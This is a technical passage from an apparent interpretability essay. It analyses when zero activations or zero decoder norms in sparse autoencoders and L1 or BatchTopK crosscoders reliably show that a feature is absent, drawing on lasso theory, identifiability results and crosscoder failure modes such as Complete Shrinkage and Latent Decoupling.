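All these thresholds are multiples of $\lambda$, so the reliability of a zero depends on how $\lambda$ is chosen. According to Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, the standard method is cross-validation, which fits the lasso on part of the data, tests its predictions on the rest, and keeps the $\lambda$ that predicts best. Cross-validation tends to select too many variables.

When the lasso's penalty is chosen for prediction, the model includes inactive variables because a penalty large enough to exclude them would shrink the real coefficients too much. Suppose that only one of 1,000 perpendicular variables is active, that its coefficient is large, and that the noise in each measured strength has standard deviation $\sigma$. A penalty of $3.7\sigma$ will usually exclude all 999 inactive variables, but it also shrinks the one real coefficient by $3.7\sigma$, which adds $13.7\sigma^2$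 to the expected squared error. Lowering the penalty to $2.6\sigma$ reduces this added error to $6.8\sigma^2$. The model now includes about nine inactive variables, but their coefficients are so small that they add only $1.7\sigma^2$. The best penalty for prediction is close to this one, and it gives a model with about nine false variables and one true one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove a general version. In their example, all variables are independent except one correlated pair, which is nearly the easiest case. With the penalty that gives the best predictions, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set still approaches 1 as the data and the number of variables grow. A larger penalty can select the right set. Zhang and Huang likewise note that the theoretical case for cross-validation is unclear when the aim is to select variables.

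This bias makes a false claim of absence less likely. If the example with 1,000 variables has a second active variable with a coefficient of $5\sigma$, the lasso misses it in about 10% of cases at the larger penalty and about 1% at the smaller one. A zero therefore deserves more trust than a selected variable when $\lambda$ has been tuned for prediction. This tuning also lowers the threshold for masking, but it cannot prevent substitution.

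A penalty chosen to avoid false discoveries makes the lasso miss real links. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated a network of 1,000 variables with 1,747 true links and set a strict penalty to keep the lasso from joining unrelated parts of the network. From 600 observations, it recovered 1,109 of the true links and added only two false ones, but it missed the other 638, or 37%. Well over 99% of its zeros were still correct because almost all of the roughly half a million possible pairs have no link, so that rate is a poor guide to how often the lasso misses a link that exists.

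Researchers who train sparse autoencoders and crosscoders often choose the penalty to reach a target number of active latents, as Minder and colleagues did. This penalty may be much larger than the one that predicts best, in which case the zeros are less reliable than they would be if the penalty had been tuned for prediction.

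## Where sparse autoencoders depart from the lasso

For each token, a sparse autoencoder does something close to a lasso regression. The response is the token's activation vector $\mathbf{h}(x)$ minus the decoder bias, the variables are the decoder directions, and the coefficients are the latent activations. Each coordinate of the vector is one observation, so the sample size is the width of the layer, regardless of how much text the autoencoder was trained on. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the width is 2,304, so a dictionary of 73,728 latents has 32 variables for every observation. For a crosscoder, the response is the activations of both models stacked into one vector, and each variable is a latent's two decoder directions stacked the same way.

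*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes training with an L1 penalty as learning to approximate the lasso in a single pass. The comparison is good, but sparse autoencoders meet none of the conditions that the lasso's guarantees assume: a known dictionary, an exact solver, a growing amount of data, and a penalty that falls as the data grow.

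### The dictionary is learned

The lasso's screening property applies only to the candidate variables. If training never produced a direction for a feature, that feature has no coefficient, and its contribution can only count as noise in the lasso's theory.

This noise can also create false zeros for features that are in the dictionary. Suppose a missing feature has strength 1 and an inner product of −0.3 with a latent in the dictionary. The missing feature lowers that latent's measured strength by 0.3, so the latent stays at zero unless its own feature is stronger than 0.3 plus the usual threshold. Lasso theory normally assumes that noise is unrelated to the variables, but the features a dictionary leaves out are probably related to those it contains.

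Training can also produce substitutes. In the earlier example of substitution, the dictionary happened to contain a direction that combined two features. An autoencoder can learn such a direction if the two features often occur together, because using one latent for the pair is sparser than using two. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for any fixed sparsity budget, the dictionary that reconstructs best may have latents that mix several concepts.

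In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that one training algorithm recovers every feature's direction when the data come from their model and meet certain conditions. The model assumes that each activation vector is an exact sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and it allows more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent activates. The guarantee does not extend to L1 or TopK training. It also covers only the directions, so a latent with the correct direction can still be zero on an input where its feature is present.

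The classical results for the L1 objective are local. In 2010, Gribonval and Schnass proved that the true dictionary is likely to be a local minimum, meaning that no small change to its directions would lower the L1 objective. Their proof requires enough sparse data and a sufficiently incoherent dictionary with exactly as many directions as dimensions. Training that starts close to such a dictionary should then converge to it, but training from a random start might converge elsewhere. The result also doesn't cover a dictionary with 32 times as many directions as dimensions.

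### One pass instead of a solver

A lasso solver repeatedly adjusts each variable in light of the others, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes each latent by applying a cut-off to one weighted sum of the activations. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder must sometimes get the coefficients wrong, even where sparse recovery is possible in principle. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

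The three colours from earlier show why. Their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and we assume that at most two are on at once. Every input then has exactly one correct non-negative description, which a lasso restricted to non-negative coefficients finds as its penalty approaches zero. But no encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$ can read red correctly on all of these inputs. To read red correctly at any strength when it is on alone, the bias must be zero and $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{red}}$ must be 1. For the reading to stay the same when green is added, $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{green}}$ must be 0, and the same goes for blue. These three inner products sum to 1, but they would have to sum to 0 because the three directions sum to zero.

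The encoder has to compromise, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work out one compromise exactly. They study an autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no bias and no L1 penalty. If $\mathbf{W}$ holds the true feature directions and $\mathbf{x}$ their strengths, the activations are $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$. For features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, they derive a solution that minimises the reconstruction error, in which the latents learn the true directions and produce

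$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}).$$

So the dictionary is right and the readings can still be wrong. In their example of a vanishing feature, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent's reading is its own feature's strength minus half the sum of the other two:

$$0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3, \qquad 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, \qquad 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3.$$

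After the ReLU, the autoencoder reports 0.3, 0 and 0, although all three features are present.

The zeros for the second and third features have different causes. Equal amounts of all three features cancel, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce exactly the same activations as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A non-negative lasso would return $0.4 - 2\lambda$, $0.2 - 2\lambda$ and 0, which keeps the second feature for any $\lambda$ below 0.1, so the encoder caused the second zero. No method could avoid the third zero from these activations alone, because they are identical in the two cases. That zero is arguably not even false, since the layer itself has lost the information.

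Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears under extreme sparsity. If features almost never occur together and no two directions have a positive inner product, a single active feature gives every other latent a reading of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero. With as many latents as features, this solution is also unique. But the theorem applies in the limit where each input has at most one feature, and autoencoders often use dozens of latents per token. The paper also concludes that full disentanglement is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity, which goes further than its theorems show. They cover only one kind of encoder, and the lasso does better on the same example.

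How much a better solver helps in practice depends on the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues ran a small test in which they gave each method the true dictionary, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input scored highest.

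An iterative solver's advantage over an encoder can vanish when the dictionary is learned. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, a standard iterative solver for the lasso. Recovery of the true features barely improved, because an exact solver cannot correct wrong directions in the dictionary. With 5,000 features, a version that also used FISTA to learn the dictionary did no better than autoencoders, and its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews such solvers and finds that their practical benefit depends on the task.

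The encoder's errors can produce extra active latents as well as extra zeros. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods with the same L1 penalty on one layer of GPT-2. The standard autoencoder had about 36 active latents per token, and one with a hidden layer in its encoder had about 31. An iterative method had about 19, after they discarded values below 0.00001. Each method learned its own dictionary, and they say the iterative one was not well tuned, so the differences between these counts are not due to the encoder alone. Still, a researcher who replaces the encoder with a solver should expect some zeros to become positive and some positive activations to become zero.

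### A fixed penalty and a fixed sample

In lasso theory, the threshold for detecting a variable can shrink towards zero as the number of observations $n$ grows. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, lets the penalty fall with $n$, but slowly enough to stay above the noise. In his scaling, a penalty of $\log n / \sqrt{n}$ works when the number of variables is fixed. A variable of any given strength will then exceed the threshold once there are enough observations.

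An L1 autoencoder never benefits from this, because its $n$ is the width of the layer and its penalty stays fixed. With the loss given earlier and perpendicular directions, an exact solver would return zero for every feature weaker than $\lambda/2$, regardless of how many tokens were used in training. The cut-off in TopK varies between inputs and rises when many strong features are present.

More text adds no observations to the regression for any particular token, though it improves the dictionary by supplying more examples of rare features and more contexts that separate one feature from another. Mencattini and colleagues explain that sparse coding solves a separate problem for each activation vector, and that the autoencoder's encoder is a shortcut for solving them all. The loss is a sum over tokens with no term linking them, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change it.

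The drawback is easiest to see in images, where a vision model has one activation vector for each small patch. Mencattini and colleagues show latents for grass or a staircase that do not activate on some patches in the middle of the object. Their alternative adds a loss term that favours agreement between neighbouring patches, so that each patch's encoding can use evidence from the patches around it. On synthetic data it recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. Ordinary autoencoders and crosscoders for language models have no such term.

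Collecting many zeros only partly makes up for this. If a latent stays at zero on a thousand sentences about flattery, chance noise is a poor explanation. But the sentences are all encoded with the same dictionary and threshold, and they probably share many of the same overlapping features, so whatever kept the latent at zero on one sentence may have done so on all of them.

### How many active latents the guarantees allow

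The mapping lets us check whether the lasso's guarantees for exact selection could apply to a realistic autoencoder, such as the one with the dictionary of $p = 73{,}728$ unit-length directions in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions.

Zhao and Yu's worst-case guarantee requires a coherence below $1/(2q-1)$ for $q$ active latents, and there is a limit to how low coherence can go. Consider the $p \times p$ table of all inner products. Its diagonal entries add up to $p$, and it has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of all its entries must add up to at least $p^2/n$. The diagonal accounts for $p$ of this total. The rest is spread over $p(p-1)$ other entries, and the largest of them is at least as large as their root mean square. This gives the Welch bound on the coherence $\mu$:

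$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{p-n}{n(p-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{71{,}424}{2{,}304 \times 73{,}727}} \approx 0.0205.$$

Since $1/0.0205$ is about 48.8, $2q - 1$ must be below 48.8, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active latents. This assumes a perfectly spread-out dictionary, which may not exist at this size. If the directions are random, the closest pair has an inner product of about 0.13, and the guarantee covers at most 4.

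Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, asks about typical combinations of active latents instead of the worst possible one. If every entry of the dictionary is an independent draw from a normal distribution, exact selection with $k$ active variables switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success around

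$$n = 2k\log(p-k) + k + 1,$$

where the logarithm is natural. With $k = 98$ the right-hand side is about 2,296, and with $k = 99$ it is about 2,319. The limit for 2,304 dimensions is therefore 98.

Wainwright's threshold follows from the irrepresentable condition, which requires a certain sum to stay below 1 in absolute value for every inactive variable. In a random dictionary, this sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/(n-k-1)}$. The largest of the $p-k$ sums is roughly $\sqrt{2\log(p-k)}$ standard deviations from zero. Setting the product of these two expressions equal to 1 and solving for $n$ gives the threshold.

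Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders often operate close to this line. Minder and colleagues aimed for about 100 active latents, and Chaudhry and colleagues tested settings from about 16 to 128. But the threshold rests on several assumptions. The directions have to be random, the noise independent, the true coefficients large enough and the penalty well chosen, and the dictionary must contain every active feature. The result is also asymptotic, so at any finite size success declines gradually around the threshold. Using the same normal approximation, one can estimate how many inactive latents would violate the irrepresentable condition on an average input:

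| Active latents | Standard deviation of the sum | Inactive latents violating the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | about 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.21 | about 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.26 | about 11 |
| 200 | 0.31 | about 87 |

At 100 active latents, about four in five inputs would have no violation. An autoencoder's latent activations cannot be negative, so only violations on the positive side matter, which halves the numbers in the last column.

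Stacking two models in a crosscoder doubles the number of coordinates from 2,304 to 4,608. With independent random decoders, this would raise the limits from 24 to 35 and from 98 to 196. But a latent that both models share may have nearly the same direction in each. If all the latents did, stacking would leave the inner products between them unchanged, and the limits would stay at 24 and 98.

All these limits apply to exact selection, which a claim of absence does not require. The zeros may therefore still be correct when more than 98 latents are active, but the simplest argument that they are correct no longer applies.

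### Does a large dictionary necessarily break the condition?

The irrepresentable condition can hold in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than dimensions. Chaudhry and colleagues write that it is "necessarily violated" in the overcomplete dictionaries used for language models, which is wrong as a general statement. Whether it holds depends on which latents are active. When only one is active, the condition holds as long as no other latent has an identical or exactly opposite direction. A random dictionary with 32 times as many directions as dimensions satisfies it on nearly every input with 50 active latents, and on most inputs with 100.

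Their claim is more plausible for trained dictionaries, which are far from random. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and measured the coherence. For TopK it rounded to 1.000 at every sparsity level they tried, so at least two latents had nearly the same direction. For their own method, a modified L1 penalty, it ranged from 0.585 to 0.989. Even a coherence of 0.585 limits the worst-case guarantee to a single active latent.

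Near-duplicate latents make the condition more likely to fail. Suppose 100 latents are active in the Gemma-sized dictionary, and one of them has an inactive near-duplicate with which its inner product is 0.9. That latent contributes 0.9 to the near-duplicate's sum, and the other active latents push the sum above 1 about 14% of the time. With an inner product of 0.99, this rises to 37%. If a dictionary has many such pairs, most inputs will probably violate the condition for at least one latent. The maximum coherence does not measure how many such pairs there are, so it is not enough to determine how often the condition fails.

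If two latents are exact duplicates, the lasso can assign the whole coefficient to either one or divide it between them without changing the objective. A zero on one latent therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent, because the other may be active.

Shrinkage does not require the condition to fail, because the lasso shrinks coefficients by the same rule when all variables are perpendicular and the condition holds easily. Chaudhry and colleagues, however, also attribute shrinkage to the failed condition, arguing that the penalty suppresses true features, which keeps correlated ones from being selected.

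Their argument about instability is stronger. Let $A$ be the set of active latents and $\mathbf{D}_A$ the matrix of their directions, with $\mathbf{D}_{A^c}$ for the inactive ones. They describe how sharply the lasso's coefficients can respond to a small change in the activations with a quantity called the Hoffman constant, which scales as

$$H_A \sim \frac{\|\mathbf{D}_{A^c}^\top \mathbf{D}_A\|}{\lambda_{\min}(\mathbf{D}_A^\top \mathbf{D}_A)}.$$

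The numerator measures the overlap between active and inactive latents. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of the active latents' inner products, which approaches zero as those latents become linearly dependent. If two active latents have an inner product of 0.9, a small change in the activations can change their coefficients by about three times as much, and at 0.99 by ten times as much.

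A single-pass encoder would need very large weights to follow such a steep function. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training keeps the weights moderate and instead pushes the unstable latents' inputs below the ReLU's cut-off. Latents below the cut-off get no gradient and never recover. These "dead" latents are zero on every input, whether or not the feature is present.

This explanation fits the general difficulty with overlapping directions, but the paper does not prove it. Its theorems show that the modified penalty makes the solution stable, but they don't show that instability causes dead latents under the ordinary penalty. The lasso's coefficients can change steeply with the input, but they change continuously as long as each input has a unique solution, although the paper calls the solution discontinuous. Dead latents are also common under TopK. At least 80% of the TopK latents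 were dead in the paper's Llama experiment, which used none of the usual techniques for reviving them, and the instability of the L1 solution cannot be the direct cause there.

### Would another training run give the same zeros?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so most of these conditions can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead check whether a second autoencoder, trained on the same data from a different random start, has zeros in the same places. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two such runs always produce approximately the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

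They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which latents are zero. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one encoder's zeros to the other's.

They also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree:

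- Both autoencoders reconstruct almost every input with little error.
- If one combines the active latents from any two inputs, their directions are close to perpendicular. More exactly, the squared length of any weighted sum of them is within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$ of the sum of the squared weights.
- Latents occur in varied enough combinations. No two always appear together, for example.
- Within each combination, the activations vary in every direction, so that they do not all lie on a line or a surface.

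The disagreement between the two runs goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The condition on perpendicularity can be estimated from data and is much weaker than the classical version, which covers every possible combination of latents, including those that never occur. But the theorem guarantees only that the runs agree, and two autoencoders can agree because both have missed the same feature.

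On a real model, the agreement between runs is modest. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and paired the latents of different runs by direction. The average overlap between the sets of active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either, was 0.398. With 40 active in each run, about 23 are shared. Each of the other 17 is active in one run while its partner in the other run is zero. Some of these partners are poor matches, since the average cosine similarity between paired directions was 0.81, so some of the disagreements involve different features. The reconstruction error was also 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, noticeably larger than the small error the theorem requires.

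Chen and colleagues' comparison of training methods gives some reason to expect L1 training to be more consistent than TopK. They rate L1 as learning consistent features across runs and TopK as not doing so. But that rating concerns which features the dictionary contains, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to assume that the zeros are consistent too.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily increase the overlap between runs. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the single-pass encoder of a modified autoencoder with one that takes five steps, the reconstruction error on Pythia fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap also fell, from 0.526 to 0.375. On synthetic data with independent random features, the same change had raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. They suspect that the remaining difficulty on real activations lies in the optimisation, since the encoder is evidently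 expressive enough.

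## How L1 and TopK crosscoders decide that one model lacks a feature

A crosscoder indicates that one model lacks a feature when the feature's decoder vector for that model has a length at or near zero. L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders learn that length under different training rules, so they produce different errors.

### A group lasso over models

Suppose the latent activations are already known and only the decoders remain to be found. Fitting the base decoders is then a regression. The latent activations are the variables, each token is an observation, and the coefficients of latent $j$ are the $d$ numbers in its base decoder. Let $\mu$ now stand for the weight of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the coherence in the Welch bound). Over all tokens, latent $j$ adds this much to the penalty:

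$$\mu\, F_j \big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}_j\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\|\big), \qquad F_j = \sum_x f_j(x).$$

A group lasso is a penalty that adds up the lengths of blocks of coefficients. According to *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection* (2021), it makes the coefficients in each block either all active or all zero. In a crosscoder, each block is one latent's decoder in one model, so the penalty deletes whole decoders, whereas the ordinary lasso deletes single coefficients.

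If the penalty were the length of the two decoders joined into one vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}_j\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\|^2}$, each latent would be a single group, and its two decoders would vanish together or not at all. Suppose a latent's chat decoder has length $c$ and its base decoder is zero. If the base model has any trace of the feature, lengthening the base decoder by a small amount $t$ reduces the reconstruction error in proportion to $t$. The joined length grows by only about $t^2/2c$, so a small enough $t$ always lowers the total loss. With a penalty on the sum of the separate lengths, the sum grows by the full $t$, so the total loss falls only if the feature is strong enough in the base model.

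Lindsey and colleagues chose separate lengths to find features specific to one layer or model, and to compare a crosscoder's loss with that of separate autoencoders. In their first crosscoder, which covered all 18 layers of a model, a feature equally strong in every layer adds 18 units to the penalty, as it would across 18 separate autoencoders. Under the joined penalty, it would add only $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.2. They concede that the joined version achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. They therefore intended the penalty to be able to delete a decoder, but it also deletes decoders for features the model has.

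### Complete Shrinkage

Take one latent with activations $f_1, \dots, f_n$ on $n$ tokens. Suppose the base model has its feature with strength $a$, meaning that the feature contributes $a f_i \mathbf{u}$ to the base activations on token $i$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction of length one. The best base decoder points along $\mathbf{u}$, and only its length $b$ is in question. With half the squared error, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

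$$\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2 \sum_i f_i^2 + \mu\, b \sum_i f_i.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and keeping $b$ from going negative, gives

$$b = \max\Big(0,\; a - \mu\,\frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i^2}\Big).$$

Here soft-thresholding applies again, but to a decoder's length instead of a single coefficient. When a feature is present in the base model but falls below the cut-off, its base decoder shrinks to zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage.

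For a latent whose activation is always 1 when it is active, the cut-off is $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3 and the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. The decoders then have lengths 0.7 and 0, so the relative decoder norm is 1.0 and the latent is labelled "chat-only". The correct relative decoder norm is 0.875, which would leave the latent unlabelled. The joined penalty would have shrunk both lengths by the same factor, to 0.71 and 0.18, and kept the relative decoder norm at 0.875.

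A decoder need not reach zero for the label to change:

| Strength in the base model (chat strength 1) | Score without the penalty | Score with $\mu = 0.3$ | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared, unchanged |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | shared to unlabelled |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | unlabelled, unchanged |
| 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.90 | unlabelled to chat-only |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.00 | unlabelled to chat-only |
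| 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | chat-only, unchanged |

Subtracting the same amount from both lengths makes the shorter one a smaller fraction of the longer one. In this example, a latent is labeled chat-only if its feature is up to 44% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, though the label is meant to allow only up to 20%.

Training on more text does not change the cut-off, because doubling the number of tokens doubles both sums in the formula. The cut-off is also the same for a feature that occurs in every tenth sentence and one that occurs once in a million, provided that each has a latent and the same strength when active. Real training adjusts the activations along with the decoders, but the formula still holds wherever training converges, because each decoder must then be the best one for the final activations. If other latents overlap with this one, $a$ is the length of the decoder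 that would best fit whatever they leave unexplained.

A rough estimate suggests that the cut-off is high enough to put some features of quite ordinary strength at risk. The loss published by Minder and colleagues uses the length of each model's error instead of its square. For a feature of constant strength, the base decoder then vanishes if the feature accounts for less than a fraction $2\mu$ of the length of the base error. Their crosscoder for Llama 3.2 1B had $\mu = 0.036$, so the limit is about 7% of that length. The crosscoder explained 76.5% of the variance with about 110 active latents. If those latents were perpendicular and equally strong, the limit would be roughly two-fifths of a typical latent's contribution.

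The risk may also be greater for the base model than for the chat model. In the Gemma 2 2B pair that Minder and colleagues studied, the chat model had larger activations and larger decoders for shared latents. If both models have the same cut-off, a feature is therefore more likely to fall below it in the base model. Scaling the two models' activations to a common size, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the layers in their 18-layer experiment, would reduce this imbalance but not lower the cut-off.

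### Latent Decoupling

The base decoder can also be zero for a feature that is strong in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, but some texts activate it in both, some only in the chat model and some only in the base model. An informative dictionary would have a latent for each case, but Minder and colleagues show that an L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with only two latents. One has only a chat decoder and covers every occurrence in the chat model, and the other has only a base decoder and covers every occurrence in the base model.

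The costs are equal because the penalty treats the two decoders separately. Where the concept is present in both models with activation $\alpha$, a shared latent costs the left-hand side below, and the two exclusive copies cost the right-hand side:

$$\mu\alpha\big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\big) = \mu\alpha\big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}\| + 0\big) + \mu\alpha\big(0 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\big).$$

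The reconstructions are also identical. Only the L0 differs, at 1 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair, and the L1 penalty doesn't count latents.

Because a shared latent and two exclusive copies can have the same penalty, small differences between the models will favour splitting. A shared latent has one activation for both models, so its strengths in the two models must rise and fall together. Suppose that on half the inputs the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and on the other half the reverse. A shared latent with equal decoders can at best rebuild 0.75 in each model, which is wrong by 0.25 everywhere. Two exclusive copies rebuild every value exactly with the same penalty. Replacing any shared latent with two copies leaves the loss unchanged, and adjusting the copies separately can then only lower it.

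The limited size of the dictionary is the main thing that discourages splitting, because two copies use two latents. But splitting can also use fewer latents than the informative description, as in the example with three kinds of text, where it needs two instead of three. Still, splitting is uncommon in practice. In the crosscoder Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 1% of the million latents were exclusive to either model.

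Latent Decoupling produces exclusive latents in pairs, one per model, which may explain a symmetry that puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. They consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, and the ones they could interpret were active in similar contexts. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry. They could not reproduce the symmetry by simulating models that had some shared features and some of their own, but they could when both models had the same features and differed only in how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once then appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. If this explanation is right, many of the exclusive latents they found represented concepts that both models had. But an open replication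 of the original crosscoder on other models found no such symmetry, so the explanation may not apply everywhere.

After Latent Decoupling, the base model's version of the feature is still in the dictionary under a different latent, whereas after Complete Shrinkage it is left in the reconstruction error. Latent Scaling uses this difference to tell the two apart. A chat-only label caused by decoupling can be partly right, since there may be contexts in which only the chat model activates the concept.

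### What BatchTopK changes

A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty with a ranking of activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, of which the top $nk$ survive. The score that it ranks for latent $j$ on input $x$ is

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}_j\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\|\big).$$

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives dead latents. After training, the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold, $\theta$, which is the lowest surviving score in each batch, averaged over many batches. Barez and colleagues note that with this threshold, an input's active latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

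Removing the penalty removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. The part of the loss that depends on the base decoder's length is then $\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2\sum_i f_i^2$, which is smallest at $b = a$. The feature with strengths 1 and 0.25 keeps decoders of those lengths and a score of 0.875. The score $v_j$ still includes the decoder lengths, but a longer base decoder can only help a latent stay active.

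BatchTopK also breaks the tie behind Latent Decoupling, because two exclusive copies use two of the $nk$ places where a shared latent uses one. Each copy also has only part of the shared latent's score, so it is more likely to fall below the cut-off. Splitting can still help if the models' strengths differ greatly and the second place would not be more useful elsewhere. Minder and colleagues add the condition that the dictionary must have room for the extra latent needed to describe the three kinds of text separately.

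Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, attribute both faults to the L1 penalty penalising total activation strength instead of the number of active latents. They expect TopK and JumpReLU to work about as well as BatchTopK. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active ones. On the Gemma pair, switching to BatchTopK removed nearly all the false chat-only labels that their tests could detect.

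When a feature is absent from one model, an L1 crosscoder can give its latent a decoder of exactly zero there, because the L1 penalty acts as a group lasso. A BatchTopK crosscoder fits its decoders by least squares, which almost never produces an exact zero. For example, a refusal latent might be active after harmful requests, while the base model represents harmful requests but has no concept of refusing. If other latents leave part of the harmful-request representation unexplained, the refusal latent's base decoder will fit that part and have a positive length. Under BatchTopK, an auditor therefore always has to judge absence by whether a decoder is shorter than some cut-off, and a decoder of moderate length may describe something that only accompanies the concept.

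### A preference for shared latents

Fixing the number of latents a crosscoder can use favours those that are useful in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, one latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and another reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. If there is room for only one, the crosscoder keeps the shared latent because it reduces the total loss by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model and is the one an auditor is looking for.

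L1 crosscoders have a similar bias, but it affects only which features get a latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty and reduces error by twice as much, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, shared features therefore take most of the latents, and an exclusive latent has to be active more often than a shared one to be included. The exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many seemed to mix unrelated subjects. Once an exclusive feature has a latent, though, whether that latent activates on an input depends only on whether its benefit outweighs its own L1 penalty. Under BatchTopK, it must also compete with all the other latents in the batch to be active.

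The scoring rule adds to this bias. To exceed $\theta$, a feature found in only one model needs a strength of $\theta$ there, but a feature equally strong in both needs only $\theta/2$ in each. For example, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model alone explains more squared error than one of strength 0.6 in both models (1.0 against 0.72), but it gets a lower score (1.0 against 1.2). Minder and colleagues tried scoring latents by the length of their concatenated decoder vectors, which would rank the exclusive feature higher (1.0 against 0.85). This did not produce more latents that passed their tests for being chat-specific, so the scoring rule may be a minor part of the problem.

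They also tried giving each model its own budget of $k$ places and scoring a latent in each model by that model's decoder alone. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. This is probably because, with separate budgets, a shared latent and a pair of exclusive copies again take up the same number of places, one in each budget. The rule that keeps BatchTopK from splitting shared features also crowds out exclusive ones, and it seems hard to prevent the splitting without the crowding out.

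The bias should matter most when fine-tuning has changed the model very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that the features added by narrow fine-tuning are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss, so shared latents almost always take the available slots. Its method reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents, gives them a separate, smaller budget, and uses only them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Simulations by Jiralerspong and Bricken are consistent with this bias, since every crosscoder design they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Dumas and colleagues avoided competition between shared and exclusive latents by training an ordinary autoencoder on the difference between chat and base activations. It found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did.

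For absence claims, BatchTopK exchanges one error for another. An L1 crosscoder tends to produce a latent with a false zero for one of the models. A BatchTopK crosscoder is more likely to have no latent at all for a feature exclusive to one model, and then it gives no sign that the models differ. Both a long list of chat-only latents from an L1 crosscoder and an empty list from a BatchTopK crosscoder are therefore suspect.

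### A cut-off that depends on the other features

The L1 cut-off is a fixed strength when the loss uses squared errors. Under BatchTopK, the cut-off $\theta$ is the lowest score among the activations that are kept, so it depends on what else is in the text. If researchers train on a corpus with more strong features per token, $\theta$ rises and faint features fall below it, even though those features and the models are unchanged. A latent below the cut-off contributes nothing to either model's reconstruction, so a weak feature can seem to be missing from both.

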